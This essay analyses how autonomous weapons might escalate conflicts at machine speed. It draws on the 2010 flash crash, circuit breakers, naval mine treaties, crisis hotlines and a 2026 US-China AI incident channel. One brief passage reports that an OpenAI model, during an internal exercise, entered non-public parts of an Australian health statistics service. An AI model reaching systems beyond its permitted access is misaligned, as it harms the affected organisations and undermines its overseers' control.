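At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Five seconds is too short for people to discuss anything, so the halt probably worked by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another and giving buyers' orders time to arrive. The program that had helped to start the fall kept running and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, while prices were climbing.

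Waddell & Reed denied that its order had disrupted the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes the argument that the E-Mini had risen during the sale. That rise came only after the halt, so it is weaker evidence for the denial than it seems.

The prices of individual shares then collapsed too, and this time automatic pauses did harm. Many trading firms have private safeguards that stop their programs when prices move beyond a set limit. At about 2:45, many of these safeguards stopped trading at the same time. Staff had to work out whether their data were wrong or there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms came back with fewer offers, and a significant number withdrew altogether. With hardly any buyers left, orders to sell at the market price were matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to be used. Some shares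 sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The exchange's halt stopped both buyers and sellers, while the private pauses removed buyers and left the sell orders in place. This difference matters for weapons because a navy can install a halt in its own boats but not in its rival's.

### What the exchanges changed

American exchanges adopted a circuit breaker for the whole market after the crash of 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger it. That June the SEC, the main American stock market regulator, approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2012 it approved a replacement called limit up-limit down.

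Under that rule, a share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can buy or sell it below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes, according to *Stock market circuit breakers*, a government guide for investors. The band prevents extreme trades and lets ordinary ones continue, much as a rule could allow the patrol boat at the reef to fire warning shots but nothing more.

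The thresholds for halting the whole market are now lower. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. On 6 May 2010 the main indices fell roughly 9% or 10% below the previous day's close, so a similar crash would now trigger the first halt.

A badly designed halt can speed up the fall it is supposed to stop. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Many traders seem to have sold quickly because they feared the halt would keep them from selling later. A commander who expected an automatic ceasefire after 20 shots might have a similar reason to fire sooner.

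### The "flash war" argument

Scharre has for years compared the flash crash to a possible war between machines. He is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he warned that regulators had given stock markets circuit breakers but that "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

Scharre argues that a force that reacts faster has an advantage, so its rival has to speed up too, even if the rival's officers would rather keep people in charge. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he quoted Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Each side can test its own machines but not how they will behave against the enemy's, because the enemy keeps its software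 secret. When the two sides' machines meet, they may exchange attacks faster than anyone can intervene.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an American army officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader, adds that escalation could come from individually sensible decisions. During a crash, each trader may be right to sell, though everyone loses when they all do. Similarly, software designed to win a skirmish may choose the strongest reply available, and two such programs could turn the skirmish into a war neither side wants.

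The essay exaggerates the crash somewhat. It puts the fall in the Dow Jones index at more than 9% in five minutes, but the main indices had already lost over 4% before the sudden drop, which took them down another 5% or 6%.

Scharre thinks large-scale fighting at machine speed may be several decades away. Warships have had automatic air-defence modes since at least the 1980s, and crews have seldom used them in combat. These modes shoot at incoming missiles, so two ships that use them only for defence give each other nothing to shoot at. The danger grows when both sides' machines can attack whatever attacked them.

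Markets also tend to recover by themselves because low prices attract buyers, whereas retaliation may have no such natural limit. The exchanges could cancel trades later that day, but nobody can reverse deaths.

### A model of reply and counter-reply

A simple model shows when an exchange between machines would grow. Suppose each side automatically answers with *k* times the force it has just received. After *n* replies:

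force of the latest reply = force of the first attack × *k*ⁿ

All the numbers here are illustrative. If each reply takes 10 seconds and people need two minutes to intervene, the machines can reply twelve times before anyone intervenes. The table counts the first attack as 1.

| Value of *k* | Force of the twelfth reply | Total force used by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 4.7 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 13 |
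| 1.2 | 8.9 | 48.5 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 387 |

When *k* is 1.2, each reply is only 20% stronger than the attack before it, but the twelfth reply is almost nine times as strong as the first attack. When *k* is 0.8, the exchange nearly dies out before anybody intervenes.

*k* can exceed 1 even if neither side wants to escalate. Suppose both navies program their boats to match the force of any attack exactly, but the boats' sensors overestimate that force by a fifth. Each reply will then be 1.2 times as strong as the attack, and each navy will believe that it is following the rule while its rival is breaking it.

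If the two sides have different values of *k*, the exchange dies out only when the product of the two values is below 1, because one reply from each side multiplies the force by that product. If B's boats answer with 1.3 times the force and A's with 0.7, the product is 0.91 and the exchange gradually dies out. A's restraint can therefore end it without an agreement, though A will suffer more damage than it inflicts. If B answers with 1.6 times the force, the product is 1.12 and the exchange escalates despite A's restraint.

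Slowing the replies also helps. If both sides' boats waited an extra 30 seconds before each reply, only three replies would fit into two minutes, and at *k* = 1.2 the last would be 1.7 times as strong as the first attack. If A fired first and only its boats waited, there would be five replies and the last would be 2.5 times as strong. A's delay alone would still provide most of the benefit, but B could use the extra time to attack again.

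### Where ships and missiles differ from share prices

Real weapons take time to reach their targets. A subsonic anti-ship missile takes nearly six minutes to fly 100 km, so if the target's machines reply only after a hit, people would have time to intervene before the first reply. They would lose that time if the machines reply as soon as they detect a launch. They would also have little time at close range. At the reef, where A's boat may fire at two nautical miles, a shell arrives in about five seconds, so a reply within 10 seconds is realistic.

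Ammunition also sets a limit. If *k* is 1.2 and the boat that fires first carries eight missiles, in the model it will have used seven and a half of them after one minute. A might have 40 boats nearby, but even they would eventually run out and have to return to port to reload, which would give governments hours or days to talk. A trading program, by contrast, can send another thousand orders at almost no cost.

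The model also leaves out people, whose reactions change during a crisis. Once sailors have died, B's ministers might order a strike on A's shore station that no boat's software would have launched. They might also decide to do nothing, as Pakistan did in 2022. A constant *k* describes machines following rules, but it is much less useful once leaders take over.

### Cyber operations

Attacks on computer networks resemble stock market trading more closely than physical attacks do. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, summarises his view that cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed, while logistics slow down physical war. Malicious software can cross the world in less than a second, and copying it costs nothing, so neither distance nor ammunition supply limits retaliation.

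The comparison still has weaknesses. A serious attack on a network usually depends on access that people have spent months preparing, and it may work only until the victim repairs the flaw it exploits. An automatic counter-attack could use only the access its owner already had. Victims also take time to establish who attacked them, so a program that struck back within seconds could easily hit an innocent country whose computers the attacker had used.

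Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, shows that halts in software are possible but imperfect. Most specialists attribute it to the United States and Israel. It attacked only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and its programmers set a date in 2012 after which it would stop spreading. It infected roughly 100,000 computers by the autumn of 2010 but did almost no physical damage beyond the Iranian centrifuges, so the limit on targets worked much better than the limit on its spread.

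WannaCry, which the United States and Britain blame on North Korea, locked computers around the world in May 2017, including many in British hospitals. Each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it received an answer. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address without knowing it would trigger the shutdown, and stopped most of the attack. Building an off-switch into a weapon carries a risk, because an enemy who finds the switch can use it.

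### Limits built into a weapon

A's navy could install several kinds of automatic halt in its patrol boats without anyone else's agreement. Each kind needs a trigger and gives B something to exploit.

| Limit | What triggers it | How a rival could exploit it | Whether outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The boat's navigation system | Falsify its position, or wait just outside the boundary | Partly, by watching where boats go |
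| Duration | A clock on board | Wait until the time runs out | Partly, if the boats visibly go home |
| Type of target | Recognition software | Disguise a warship as a civilian vessel | Hardly at all |
| Number of shots | A counter or an empty magazine | Use up the shots with cheap decoys | Only if inspectors can count the ammunition |
| Human approval before widening an engagement | The boat's request to an officer | Jam the radio link | No, because approved and unapproved shots look alike |
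| Self-deactivation | A timer or the loss of contact | Jam the link to disarm the boat | Sometimes, by examining a recovered weapon |

A limit on where the boats can operate would keep them away from B's coastguard most of the time, but false satellite signals could lead them outside the permitted area. A short tether or a small fuel tank would be a cruder limit but harder to get around. A boat with fuel for only 40 km can't travel 100 km into B's waters, whatever signals it receives.

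Target limits work only if the system identifies targets correctly. The Patriot batteries in the Iraq war had strict limits, but these did not save the aircraft that their software misclassified. A target limit would still help the patrol boat if it permitted only targets that are hard to confuse with anything else, such as missiles already flying towards the boat at high speed.

A limit on shots requires no identification. If the boat had to stop after three shots until an officer reset it, it could still kill people with those three. But the limit would keep one boat's mistake from becoming a long exchange, and in the model *k* would drop to zero once the boat reached it. B could exploit the limit by sending three cheap uncrewed boats to use up the shots, followed by a real attacker. A missile boat carrying only three missiles would have the same problem, but B's officers could believe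 in that limit more easily than in one set in software.

A state could require human approval for widening an engagement rather than for every shot. The boat could defend itself against the vessel attacking it, but would need permission before it fired at a second vessel, used a heavier weapon or followed anyone into B's waters. This rule applies at the point where an error could turn into a battle. It also avoids asking an officer to approve hundreds of routine decisions, a task that encourages automation bias.

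The difficulty is deciding what the boat should do when nobody answers. If it holds fire, B can keep it from firing by jamming the radio. If it fires anyway, the rule won't stop it when the radio is jammed, which is likely in a crisis. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep working when jamming cuts the link to an operator, so a halt that relies on that link makes them less appealing.

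In peacetime, holding fire is usually the better choice. A might lose an uncrewed boat, but Lin-Greenberg's wargame suggests that A's leaders could tolerate that. Firing by mistake could do A far more harm. This may not hold during a war, because a boat that stops whenever the enemy jams it is almost useless. A's navy could therefore use one setting in peace and another in war. But switching to the wartime setting during a crisis would carry the same danger as the changes of setting in RAND's wargame, and B might think A was preparing to attack.

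### Naval mines and the rules of 1907

States have agreed on automatic halts for a weapon before. A contact mine, which explodes when a ship touches it, is about the simplest weapon that attacks without a further human decision. Both navies laid mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and many broke loose and kept killing sailors and fishermen from neutral China after the war ended.

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines set three requirements for the weapons themselves. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it, an anchored mine as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo when it missed. States also promised to warn shipping about minefields they were no longer watching, but only as soon as military needs allowed.

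These halts had the unusual advantage that nobody had to judge whether a crisis was escalating, because a mine became safe when its mooring broke. Other states could also check compliance to some degree. If a drifting mine washed ashore still live, the navy that made it had either broken the rule or built a faulty mechanism. The software in a recovered patrol boat would be much less conclusive, since the owner could have changed the settings in every other boat.

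The agreement was much weaker as law. It applied only if every state in a war had joined it, and Russia never did. It gave warring states room to put their military needs first, and navies laid mines in enormous numbers in both world wars. A rival could exploit the one-hour limit by staying away until the mines were harmless, although the mines would still have kept its ships out for an hour.

Later rules, such as a 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), set numerical limits. Under the protocol, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery, must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could remain dangerous after a month and up to ten after four months. The limits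 allow for some self-destruct mechanisms failing, and engineers can test a sample of mines to check whether a design meets them.

A similar rule for the patrol boat could require it to unload its gun and return to port after ten minutes without contact. Testers could measure how often it did so. They would find it much harder to measure how often it recognised a coastguard cutter in heavy rain, because they could not foresee every situation at sea.

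### A halt for both sides

None of these limits stops the other side's machines. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange could halt everyone trading its contract at the same time, but no authority can do that to rival armed forces. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout in war, though Rodriguez's summary describes circuit breakers as vital.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay proposes a treaty that would build the same automatic halt into all military AI systems. The systems would calculate an "escalation metric" from factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons used. If the metric rose too quickly, every autonomous weapon would pause or reduce its attacks. Sensors would keep working so that commanders could see what was happening.

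The proposal could fail if the two sides count shots differently. Suppose A and B agree to stop after 20 shots within ten minutes. In heavy rain, A's sensors count 20 and B's count 17. A's boats stop while B's continue, much as the private pauses in 2010 removed buyers and left the sellers. A shared count would solve this, but it would require either a data link between two navies that are firing at each other or a neutral body that both trusted to watch the reef.

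An aggressor could also stay just below the threshold. B might land soldiers on the reef without firing a shot, while any attempt by A to remove them would trigger the halt. The essay acknowledges this risk and suggests using a metric that also detects subtler aggression and allowing the defender to respond proportionately. Allowing such responses may make the halt ineffective, because each side would consider itself the defender and its own response proportionate.

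The essay cites as a precedent the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and has overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles. Its inspectors can count shells and sample the contents of tanks, but an army could replace a weapon's software minutes after inspectors left. A treaty could more realistically cover things outsiders can see or count, such as where armed uncrewed boats operate and how much ammunition they carry. Governments could also use the telephone to agree on a pause, but only as quickly as people can confer.

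Limits that A adopts alone may therefore be more useful than they first appear. They can reduce A's own *k*, though they can't protect A from B's machines, and in the model one side's restraint is sometimes enough. The experts in the drone-collision wargame reached a similar conclusion when they recommended adopting safety protocols even if China refused to follow them.

### American policy

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, although senior officers often talk as if it did. A commander who activates the patrol boat with a clear rule, in a place he understands, could satisfy the directive's wording without seeing the cutter.

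The directive includes some of the limits A's navy might use. A weapon should complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it should break off or ask its operator before continuing. The armed forces must also test weapons under realistic conditions. Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, who helped run the automation bias experiment in nine countries, on the requirement for two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either review in urgent cases. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers a law on notification of these waivers.

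The directive does not apply to mines or to autonomous cyber capabilities, which are among the fastest weapons and fit the flash crash comparison best.

In a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American forces and their allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or restricted operators' judgement. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

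Congress could make some of the rules harder to change. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate defence bill would put parts of the testing procedure into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. It would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The bill had not reached the full Senate when NOTUS reported on it. It relies on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining it.

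Meanwhile the Pentagon is trying to buy and use these machines faster. Vincent reports that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". According to the memo she obtained, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Buying the machines faster does not necessarily make them fire faster, but shorter testing would leave less chance of finding faults like the Patriot's before a war.

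### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International rules are further away. The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva in November 2026 and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The conference asked states only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

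More than 100 states had wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and hoped to negotiate a treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The Guardian's account emphasises Russia's objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

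The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, when progress in the CCW was too slow for them. Those treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers could still establish what counts as a reasonable limit on area, time or targets, but it would not bind the navies whose boats are most likely to meet at a disputed reef.

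## Crisis hotlines and the US-China channel for AI incidents

A built-in limit might stop A's patrol boat after three shots, but B's government would still have to decide whether those shots were deliberate. A can influence that decision by contacting B quickly. Since 1963 governments have set up hotlines, which are direct lines between governments or militaries for use in a crisis. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create one for incidents involving AI. The older hotlines were used for incidents caused by people's mistakes or involving machines that people controlled, so their history is useful mainly for the last three steps, when each side interprets what the other has done and responds.

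### A teleprinter between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a settlement. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his coded telegrams through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had the announcement read on Moscow radio to save time.

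The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. The line carried only text, although films usually show a red telephone. Teleprinters in each capital printed messages that arrived by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language. Text was slower than speech, but it gave translators time, left a record and kept an angry leader from blurting something out.

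Operators scrambled every message with a tape of random characters that they used only once. The matching tape had already reached the other capital through an embassy, so an outsider could not read the messages or easily forge one. The operators also sent test messages every hour, often harmless passages from literature.

Leaders first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message on the first morning. It arrived at the Pentagon, and Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, recalled having to get the line extended to the White House. The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days.

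One of those messages followed Israel's attack on the American intelligence ship USS Liberty on 8 June. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats killed 34 of the crew, and Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. The US Navy sent planes from a carrier, and Soviet officers who saw them heading towards the fighting might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson told Kosygin over the line where the planes were going and that they would only investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt's president. Two days later, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria, and Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

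### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side had to report unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. Each also had to announce in advance any missile test that would leave its own territory in the other's direction. They would use the hotline for urgent messages.

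These rules are weakened by letting each government judge for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report. There is no public sign that the United States sent a notice about the false alarm of November 1979, or that the Soviet Union sent one about Petrov's in 1983. A government that has just decided an alarm was false can easily decide that it created no risk, and saying nothing spares it embarrassment. An equivalent rule for the reef would work better with a simpler trigger, such as any shot by an uncrewed vessel at another state's vessel. A duty officer can confirm such a shot within minutes, without predicting how B will react.

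The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with far more common behaviour. American and Soviet warships had spent years shadowing and crowding each other, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to stay well clear of the other side's ships. Captains could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at those ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not make mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. The two navies also adopted special signals, for example to show that a carrier was about to launch aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

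Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents since the last meeting, often with photographs. The meetings were mostly private, which made it easier to admit fault. According to John Lehman, the American navy secretary in the 1980s, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40. Relations between the two countries had also improved in the early 1970s, so the agreement probably wasn't the only cause of the decline.

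The agreement also did little to prevent collisions that a government wanted. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage. The agreement had made accidents rarer, so the bumping was easier to recognise as deliberate. The governments settled the dispute over passage the following year in a separate document.

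### Twenty-seven minutes over Syria

In October 2015 the American and Russian militaries signed a memorandum on flight safety over Syria, where both were carrying out air strikes. Officers at an American-run air operations centre in Qatar and at Russia's Hmeimim air base then spoke by telephone, usually every day.

On 17 September 2016, American-led coalition aircraft attacked what their crews believed were Islamic State fighters near the city of Deir ez-Zor. The men were fighting for the Syrian government, Russia's ally, and dozens died. The coalition had told Russian officers about the strike beforehand but had given them the wrong location. A Russian officer called to report the mistake, but his usual contact was away from the phone and he chose to wait for him. According to the American military's investigation, 27 minutes passed before the caller delivered the message, and the coalition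 carried out 15 of its 37 attacks in that time. The coalition stopped soon after it received the message.

This is probably the clearest case of a hotline ending a mistaken attack, and it also shows how a minor staffing problem can lead to deaths. The line worked, and the American who first picked up could have passed the warning on, but nobody had told the Russian caller that any officer on duty could take the message.

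### Unanswered calls to Beijing

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 110 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. The two presidents had shared a hotline since 1998, and their militaries had agreed that year to consult on safety at sea. Even so, by American accounts, senior Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for about 12 hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States delivered a letter saying that it was very sorry about the pilot's death and the landing.

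In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to add a telephone link of their own. On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. In November 2024 China's defence minister again declined to meet Austin. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reports that this was the first breakdown of the talks in a year.

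Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, complained in 2021 that calls on such lines had rung for hours in empty rooms. Western specialists offer two explanations. Chinese officers may not be allowed to discuss a crisis until party leaders have agreed on a position, which takes time. China may also stay silent on purpose, because it objects to American surveillance flights near its coast and thinks that a reliable hotline would embolden the United States by making them less risky.

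The first explanation fits 2001 better. In 2023 China promptly declined the request. Better equipment would not have helped in either case.

### What a line needs before a crisis

The officer in Qatar could have aircraft called off once he knew of the mistake, and that authority matters more than his rank. An official who has to consult three ministries before saying anything is of little use in the first hour. India's silence about its stray missile in 2022 shows that the other side may not be told of an accident when one service controls the weapon and another runs the hotline. A duty officer at A's naval headquarters would therefore need standing permission to report that a boat had fired, even before anyone had decided how to explain it.

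The line also needs staff who can take a message at any hour in either language, without waiting to hear from someone they know. Recognizing a voice is also less reliable than it was, because software can imitate a minister well enough to fool someone who knows him. The single-use tapes of 1963 solved this problem for text, and modern digital signatures can do the same, though they prove only who sent a message and not that it is true.

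The habit of regular use is the hardest of these to create. If two militaries test a line every hour, both quickly notice when it goes dead and look for a fault. If they use it only twice a year, an unanswered call could mean a broken cable, a public holiday or a decision to stay silent. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 built this habit by exchanging thousands of routine treaty notices over the years, so the staff were used to one another's messages before anything went wrong.

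### The channel agreed in September 2026

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in a single sentence. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) also gave the channel one sentence, which was almost identical but used "AI" in place of "SI".

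Both statements also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The passages set side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ slightly on its timing. The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese expected it "in" November. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

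Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other. The channel restricts neither country's technology and includes no means of enforcement or verification. These limits probably made agreement possible. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

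The closest precedent is a 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to tell each other about serious cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to send Russia a warning about Russian interference in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny any involvement.

### Weapons, or only advanced models?

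Neither government has published a definition of an incident, so outsiders can't be sure whether the channel covers an autonomous patrol boat that fires on the wrong ship. Most of the evidence suggests that the channel is mainly for incidents involving advanced AI models.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue on 10 November, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also described a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that these would be incidents involving either side's models. The Treasury would be an unusual department to run a weapons hotline, and the Chinese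 statement also deals with the militaries separately.

Some evidence suggests that the channel is broader. Lonergan writes that American officials first proposed it for reporting AI-related national security incidents, which could include a misfiring weapon. Image-recognition software on a patrol boat is AI in the ordinary sense, and neither text excludes it. But in an emergency, an American officer would more likely call the Chinese military than the Chinese officials who discuss model testing.

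The channel does seem to fit one kind of event that EconoTimes mentions. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If the computers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company and might reasonably have suspected American intelligence. An early warning from Washington could have prevented that suspicion. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice or how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

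The public also does not know which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert or what each side would report, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Some incidents could belong to either line, such as the false chatbot report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship that spring. Software made the error, but the armed forces would have carried out the boarding, so officials on each line could have assumed that those on the other were handling it.

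The governments also have not announced who will answer. The Treasury secretary was to lead the American side of the September talks, according to Chen (2026) in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. The White House National Security Council and the State Department had jointly led it in the earlier talks, which China tended to treat as part of stabilising the whole relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The delegations were mismatched in those talks too. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a May 2024 meeting in Geneva on military AI at which American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

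A mismatch like that matters more in an emergency than in a seminar, because the person who receives an alert has to understand it and know whom to contact. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to set thresholds and authorise a response, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". That is a fair point, but the two countries could open a channel first and settle the thresholds as they use it. The Syria line began with the fairly narrow purpose of keeping aircraft from colliding, but it also helped to stop a mistaken air strike.

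### The military memorandum

Weapons accidents would fit better under the planned memorandum between the two militaries. Their crisis communications working group met in Washington for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the officials discussed additional channels and ways to communicate "expediently and effectively". Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that, according to China's defence ministry, the two sides discussed avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation.

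A Pentagon director and a senior colonel led the delegations. Officials at that level can work out procedures, but they would not decide how to respond if a ship were sunk. In mid-November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), the Russian magazine Profil's summary of a South China Morning Post report, said that disagreements within the American administration were slowing work on the memorandum. The two sides were trying to agree on it before their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it appears to be still unsigned.

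The United States and China already have something like the yearly naval reviews of the Cold War. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed the past year's compliance with the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These talks are probably the easiest of the current arrangements to extend to uncrewed boats, because the officers involved already deal with the waters where such boats would meet.

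### What Shenzhen added

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement has no means of verification, but it is clear about which decision it covers, and both governments published it.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is broader and vaguer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports how Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November. He said that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first commitment would rule out the patrol boat's standing permission to fire, but the second would probably allow it, because shots at a single vessel are hardly a major military action unless they lead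 to retaliation.

"Involved" is just as vague. The officer who activated A's boat with its rule was involved in some sense, and so was the analyst who used the chatbot to write about the Chinese ship. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding may still be politically useful, because American or Chinese officials who object to giving machines more freedom can now cite the presidents' agreement.

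The meeting seems to have changed little about the incident channel. EconoTimes reported two days beforehand that the governments had announced no date for the November exchange, and it is unclear whether officials held a separate session in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi "we are never going to have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. But a hotline has to work even when the leaders are not friends. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the military talks and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make the stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

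### An incidents agreement for machines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The new agreement would create a forum where states share information about deployed military systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing US-China talks on maritime incidents.

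Such a forum would need rules to review. The 1972 agreement assumed that a captain on the bridge could see a signal and wanted to avoid a collision. A and B could instead agree that every armed uncrewed boat must show a distinctive light, keep at least a kilometre from coastguard vessels, and stop when it receives a particular radio signal. The last rule would have saved the cutter if its busy crew had thought to send the signal. B's navy could also misuse the signal to stop A's boats before landing on the reef, so A would probably accept the rule only for vessels answering a distress call, and only for a few minutes at a time.

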